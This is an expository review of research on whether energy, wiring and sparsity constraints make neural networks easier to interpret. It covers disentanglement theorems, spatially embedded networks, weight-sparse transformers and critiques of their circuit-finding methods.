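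Lillicrap and Kording presented their view as a conjecture in 2019, before most of the work on features and circuits in language models. They allowed that researchers might one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks compactly. They also allowed that brains might turn out to be easier to understand than artificial networks, perhaps because brains are strongly modular, approximately linear or very noisy. In that case, they wrote, researchers should say precisely which of these properties helps. Engineers could then try to give artificial networks the same property.

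## Networks trained with energy, wiring or connection costs

Lillicrap and Kording allowed that brains may turn out to be easier to understand than artificial networks. If they do, the cause may be something engineers can copy. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, a forum essay, suggests two possible causes. Brains have few connections between neurons, and computations that run for a long time or spread widely use more energy. Suppose a neuron's output depends on whether a picture contains a tree. If the neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, it can combine partial evidence from many neurons. If every connection is penalized, the penalty is smaller when one neuron represents trees and passes that information on through a single connection. The essay proposes training artificial networks with similar penalties on connections and computation.

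Experiments like this directly test the argument from physical law. Researchers take a network whose computation has no physical limits, impose an artificial one, and see whether the network becomes easier to understand.

### How an energy cost separates factors

Living neurons can't have negative firing rates, and firing uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved that under certain conditions these two constraints make each neuron respond to only one thing.

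Whittington and colleagues proved that when a network's activity energy is as low as possible, each neuron depends on at most one of the factors the network represents, such as the height or brightness of an object. The proof assumes that the factors are independent and that each has mean zero, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. Each neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant baseline, and activity energy is the average of the summed squares of the activations. The total variance of the neurons is fixed so that the network can't save energy by representing nothing.

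For example, two neurons could mix two factors like this:

z₁ = 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ + b₁

z₂ = 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ + b₂.

The lowest possible value of 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ is −1.4a, when e₁ is −a and e₂ is a. This combination can occur because the factors are independent, so the first neuron needs a baseline of 1.4a to avoid negative values. The second neuron needs the same baseline, so the squared baselines add up to 2 × (1.4a)² = 3.92a². If each neuron instead represents one factor, with z₁ = e₁ + a and z₂ = e₂ + a, the squared baselines add up to only 2a².

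The rest of the energy comes from the variance, which is 2σ² for both the mixed and the selective neurons because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. For factors spread evenly between −1 and 1, a is 1 and σ² is ⅓, so the mixed neurons use 4.59 units of energy and the selective ones use 2.67.

The mixed neurons are a rotated version of the selective ones. For a rotation by any angle θ, the energy is

2σ² + 2a² · (1 + |sin 2θ|),

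which is lowest when each neuron lines up with a factor. If activations could be negative, the neurons would need no baselines, and every rotation would cost 2σ². An energy cost alone would then give the network no reason to prefer selective neurons. The ban on negative activations provides a privileged basis, and the energy cost makes it cheapest to align the factors with it.

Whittington and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of six independent factors. With all the constraints applied, including a penalty on large weights, a network with one hidden layer developed a separate sub-network for each factor. When they removed any one constraint, the neurons mixed the factors. A penalty that only encouraged sparse activity did not separate the factors. In deeper networks with non-linear inputs, the early layers mixed the factors and the later layers separated them.

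Another of their networks modelled a rodent keeping track of its own location and of nearby objects. When the objects moved between environments, the network developed two groups of neurons also found in rodents: grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places, and object-vector cells, which fire at a particular distance and direction from an object. Without the ban on negative activations, the neurons did not divide into groups.

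### The corrected theorem

A network usually receives observations that already mix the factors, such as the pixels of an image. Whittington and colleagues had a second theorem for this case, but Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in its proof. The corrected version describes the observations as x = De, where e is the list of factors and D is a table of numbers that mixes them. It makes five assumptions:

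1. The factors are independent and have the same variance and the same symmetrical range.
2. The columns of D are at right angles to one another and have the same length.
3. Each activation is a linear function of the factors and is never negative.
4. A linear read-out of the activations reproduces the observations exactly.
5. The sum of the squared read-out weights is fixed.

Under these assumptions, the representations that use the least energy have selective neurons, and at least one neuron represents each factor.

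The published version required only that the read-out weights be finite. Halving a network's activations and doubling its read-out weights would then leave its predictions unchanged but cut the activity energy to a quarter. Each repetition would lower the energy further, so no representation would have the least energy.

The published version also left out the assumption that activations are linear in the factors, and the theorem is false without it. Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample with two factors spread evenly between −1 and 1. Let

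u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2.

Four neurons represent u, −u, v and −v, each replacing negative values with zero. Subtracting the second neuron's output from the first's recovers u, and subtracting the fourth's from the third's recovers v, so no information is lost. Every neuron depends on both factors, yet the average energy is ⅔, half that of the best linear representation with the same total of squared read-out weights.

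Paired neurons like these save energy because they need no baselines. But a selective set that represents e₁, −e₁, e₂ and −e₂ in the same way uses the same amount of energy, ⅔. Selective neurons therefore no longer have an energy advantage, just as when activations could be negative. Many artificial networks contain neurons that replace negative values with zero, so they could use such pairs. Whittington and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover non-linear representations and that their evidence for those is experimental.

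### When mixing is cheaper

Independence of the factors is also a strong assumption. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with an exact condition for modularity that applies to any dataset, though still only for linear networks. The condition depends mostly on whether the factors can reach their extremes together.

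Suppose two uncorrelated factors each range from −1 to 1. Two selective neurons, one per factor, each need a baseline of 1, and the squares of these baselines add up to 2. A single neuron that adds the factors needs a baseline large enough to offset their lowest sum. If both factors are sometimes −1 at once, that baseline is 2 and its square is 4, so the selective neurons use less energy. But if the lowest sum in the data is −1.3, the square is only 1.69, and the neuron that adds the factors uses less energy.

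Because the baseline depends on the most extreme cases, a single example can decide whether the best representation is selective or mixed. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset whose best representation was selective, removed one data point, and found that it became mixed. In their tests, the new condition predicted which datasets would produce selective neurons, but a measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not.

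They found a similar pattern in non-linear networks. In one task, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to identify which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. With the biological constraints, separate neurons represented the region and the position. When the researchers removed extreme combinations of the two from the training data, individual neurons increasingly represented both. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not have this effect.

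So an energy cost favours easily interpreted neurons only for some kinds of data. Among animals, for example, size and weight rarely reach opposite extremes, since no animal is both huge and almost weightless. A network might therefore represent both with the same neurons even if training penalised every unit of activity. Similarly, in Whittington and colleagues' model of a rodent, the grid-like firing patterns shifted towards objects when those objects always stayed in the same places. Biologists have seen grid cells shift towards rewards in some experiments but not in others, and both papers explain the difference by whether location and reward varied freely.

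### Adding distance to the weights

Unlike Simon's physical hierarchies, a network's table of weights contains no distances. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, added them. They gave each neuron a position and trained the network to reduce

task error + λ · (sum of |w| · d over all connections),

where w is a connection's weight, d is its length and λ sets the strength of the cost. On simple tasks, such as computing formulas, the networks divided into modules that people could see in a drawing of the connections.

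The method also swaps neurons within a layer when this shortens the connections. Suppose two layers are one unit apart, each with two neurons one unit apart, and each neuron connects to the one diagonally opposite. Each connection is √2 long, for a total of about 2.83. Swapping the neurons in one layer, along with their connections, reduces the total to 2. The swap makes the network's diagram tidier without changing what the network computes.

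In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*, Achterberg and colleagues (2023) placed recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, in three-dimensional space. They trained the networks to make simple inferences while limiting how the neurons could communicate. The networks developed clusters of closely connected neurons, and a signal could get from any neuron to any other in a few steps. Neurons with similar functions were near one another, as in the brain.

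However, individual neurons responded to mixtures of variables, so a researcher could not have labelled each neuron with a single variable, even though the network's layout was orderly. Achterberg and colleagues describe this mixed code as energy-efficient, while Whittington and colleagues found that saving energy can separate variables. These results are compatible because the tasks and constraints were different, and Dorrell and colleagues showed that the code that uses the least energy can be mixed.

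Later studies confirm that distance affects a network's structure. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) found a range of wiring penalties that made recurrent networks sparser and more modular without reducing their accuracy. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* compared networks with recordings of human brain activity. Networks could predict the activity only if they were arranged in space the way real brain regions are. But resembling the brain is not evidence that a network is easy to explain, since brains are hard to explain too.

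### Language models with few connections

The most detailed test in language models limited the number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also limited activations, leaving about a quarter of them nonzero.

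They then tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze the rest of the model at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a sparse circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on that task.

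The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Together, the circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit.

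Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the result is high enough for two. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted two errors they had not seen before, and the full model made both. It closed long nested lists as if they were simple ones, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 after ten tokens but only 0.05 after 40. It also closed a simple list with two brackets when a comment earlier in the code contained an unmatched opening bracket.

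When Gao and colleagues held the total number of weights constant and set more of them to zero, the circuits became smaller but the model became worse at predicting code. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally capable dense one. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, but each still took about a day to interpret.

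### Checking the circuits and the weights

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a forum post describing a replication, found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks and a weaker result on the third. But it found that the search for a small circuit could produce one that the model did not use.

In one test, the model's task was to continue a sentence with "he" after a man's name and "she" after a woman's. The researcher changed the correct answers to "is" and "when", a task the model had never learned. The search still found a circuit that was more than 95 per cent accurate, with about 30 nodes compared with about ten for the original task. Removing the right nodes from a large network can apparently create a new ability.

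The search could also find a circuit that used the wrong method for a real task. In sentences about two people, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first person. The search used only examples with two people of opposite sexes, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many circuits failed completely when both people were of the same sex, though the full model usually answered correctly. The post concludes that the flaw is in the search method, not necessarily in sparse training. It also notes that setting removed nodes to zero, rather than to their averages as Gao and colleagues did, may have made the circuits less faithful.

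Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks by asking when each single weight matters. They removed a weight and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then described those places with a short computer program. To test the description, the researchers restored the weight only where the program said it mattered and calculated

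recovery = 1 − (loss with partial restoration − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss).

For example, if removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it in the described places lowers the loss to 2.002, the recovery is 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable only if its recovery was at least 0.75 in the described places and at most 0.25 everywhere else. The description could cover no more than half of the text and had to work reliably on text the language model had not seen.

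In a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15 per cent of the non-zero weights passed. The fairest comparison is between two other models with the same architecture and training text, where 9.6 per cent passed in the sparse model and 1.5 per cent in the dense one. Sparse training greatly increased the share that passed, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that worked. Some of these may need a longer description, and many hardly affect the model.

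In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited activity instead of connections. They trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each of its five layers to be active at once. To measure how easily the neurons could be explained, they had another language model describe a neuron and then use the description to predict which pieces of text would activate it. Guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were 86.6 per cent accurate for the sparse model and 60.5 per cent for a dense model that predicted text equally well.

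A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored only 66.7 per cent, so having more neurons was not the main reason for the improvement. Limiting activity makes a model less accurate, but widening its layers can compensate. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires layers about 2.3 times as wide.

### Networks wired like gene pathways

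Biologists have also tried to make networks interpretable by copying a known wiring diagram. In a biologically informed neural network, each input represents a gene, each neuron in the next layer represents a biological pathway, and a gene connects only to the pathways it belongs to. Researchers often assume that the trained weights show how strongly each gene affects each pathway.

*The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* (2026) tested this assumption on networks whose true weights were known. The researchers generated noise-free data with one network and trained a second network with identical wiring to reproduce its outputs. The second network matched the outputs perfectly but recovered neither the true weights nor the true activity of the pathways. This happened across several kinds of task, wiring diagrams and numbers of layers.

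A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose pathway P contains genes A and B, pathway Q contains genes B and C, and the output is P + Q. If the truth is

P = A + 2B and Q = C,

a network can produce the same output with

P = A and Q = 2B + C.

The wiring is correct in both cases, but a biologist who trusted the second network would be wrong about which pathway gene B acts through. More data about genes and outputs would not reveal the mistake.

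An energy cost would make the answer unique here, but not necessarily correct. If A and C vary in the same way, the solution that uses the least energy divides B equally, with P = A + B and Q = B + C, but the real organism may work differently. Measuring the activity of the pathways themselves would show which solution the organism uses. This possible mismatch is less of a problem when explaining the network itself, because its weights are known and it doesn't have to match an organism.

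### Simpler computations and clearer displays

Some of these costs change only how a network's computation is spread across its neurons. In the energy example, rotating the mixed neurons until they line up with the factors adds no information, and anyone who knew the right rotation could undo the mixing without retraining the network. The change is still useful because researchers usually don't know the right rotation in advance.

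A cost can also change the method a network uses. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* describes a network that computes exclusive-or. The network receives the usual two inputs and a third that gives the answer directly, as one of two values that differ by Δ. It can use the third input, which takes two neurons, or work out the answer from the other two inputs, which takes four neurons, one for each combination of inputs. If Δ is 0.1, using the third input requires weights that magnify the difference tenfold to change the output by 1, and large weights increase the cost. The network therefore uses the third input when Δ is large and the four-neuron method when Δ is small.

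In this example, the energy cost determines the algorithm, but the lower-energy algorithm isn't always the one people would find simpler. When Δ is small, the lower-energy algorithm uses four neurons rather than two. The original explanation for the switch was how fast the network learns each method, so energy is not the only possible one.

Sometimes a cost moves the overlap between features elsewhere instead of removing it. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier design, the softmax linear unit, that made the neurons in a layer compete so that strong activations suppressed weak ones. More neurons then had clear meanings, but the suppressed neurons still carried many overlapping features at low strength, and a later step that rescales activations could amplify those features again.

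The evidence suggests that much of the benefit of sparsity in language models comes from making their computations easier to see. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, so they may count brackets in much the same way, through a circuit that is harder to see. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers and found that each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. Networks can therefore do similar computations whether or not people can label their neurons.

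### Applying the results to ordinary models

If dense and sparse models use similar methods, researchers could study a sparse model to learn about a dense one. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with translators between their activations. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to end the text with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. The experiments covered only two simple behaviours in a four-layer model, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

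Sparse autoencoders and transcoders instead try to recover separate, sparse parts after training. Korznikov and colleagues could check how well this works because they knew the neurons of their sparse model. They gave both methods the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. The average similarity between a true neuron's output direction and the closest recovered one was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder, where 1 is a perfect match. So even when a layer consists of separate, sparse parts, the usual tools recover them only roughly.

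Researchers may be able to add some costs to a model after its original training. Barez and colleagues report that Draye and colleagues fine-tuned an existing language model so that each attention head looked at only a few tokens. Its performance stayed close to the original, and graphs of how its features affect one another became easier to analyse. This method makes attention sparse but leaves most of the model's weights dense.

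Gao and colleagues do not expect to train a fully sparse model that can compete with the most capable ones. They propose either building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and looking for patterns that recur in larger models, or making a sparse counterpart of a large model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, and that sparse connections would not make such models understandable.
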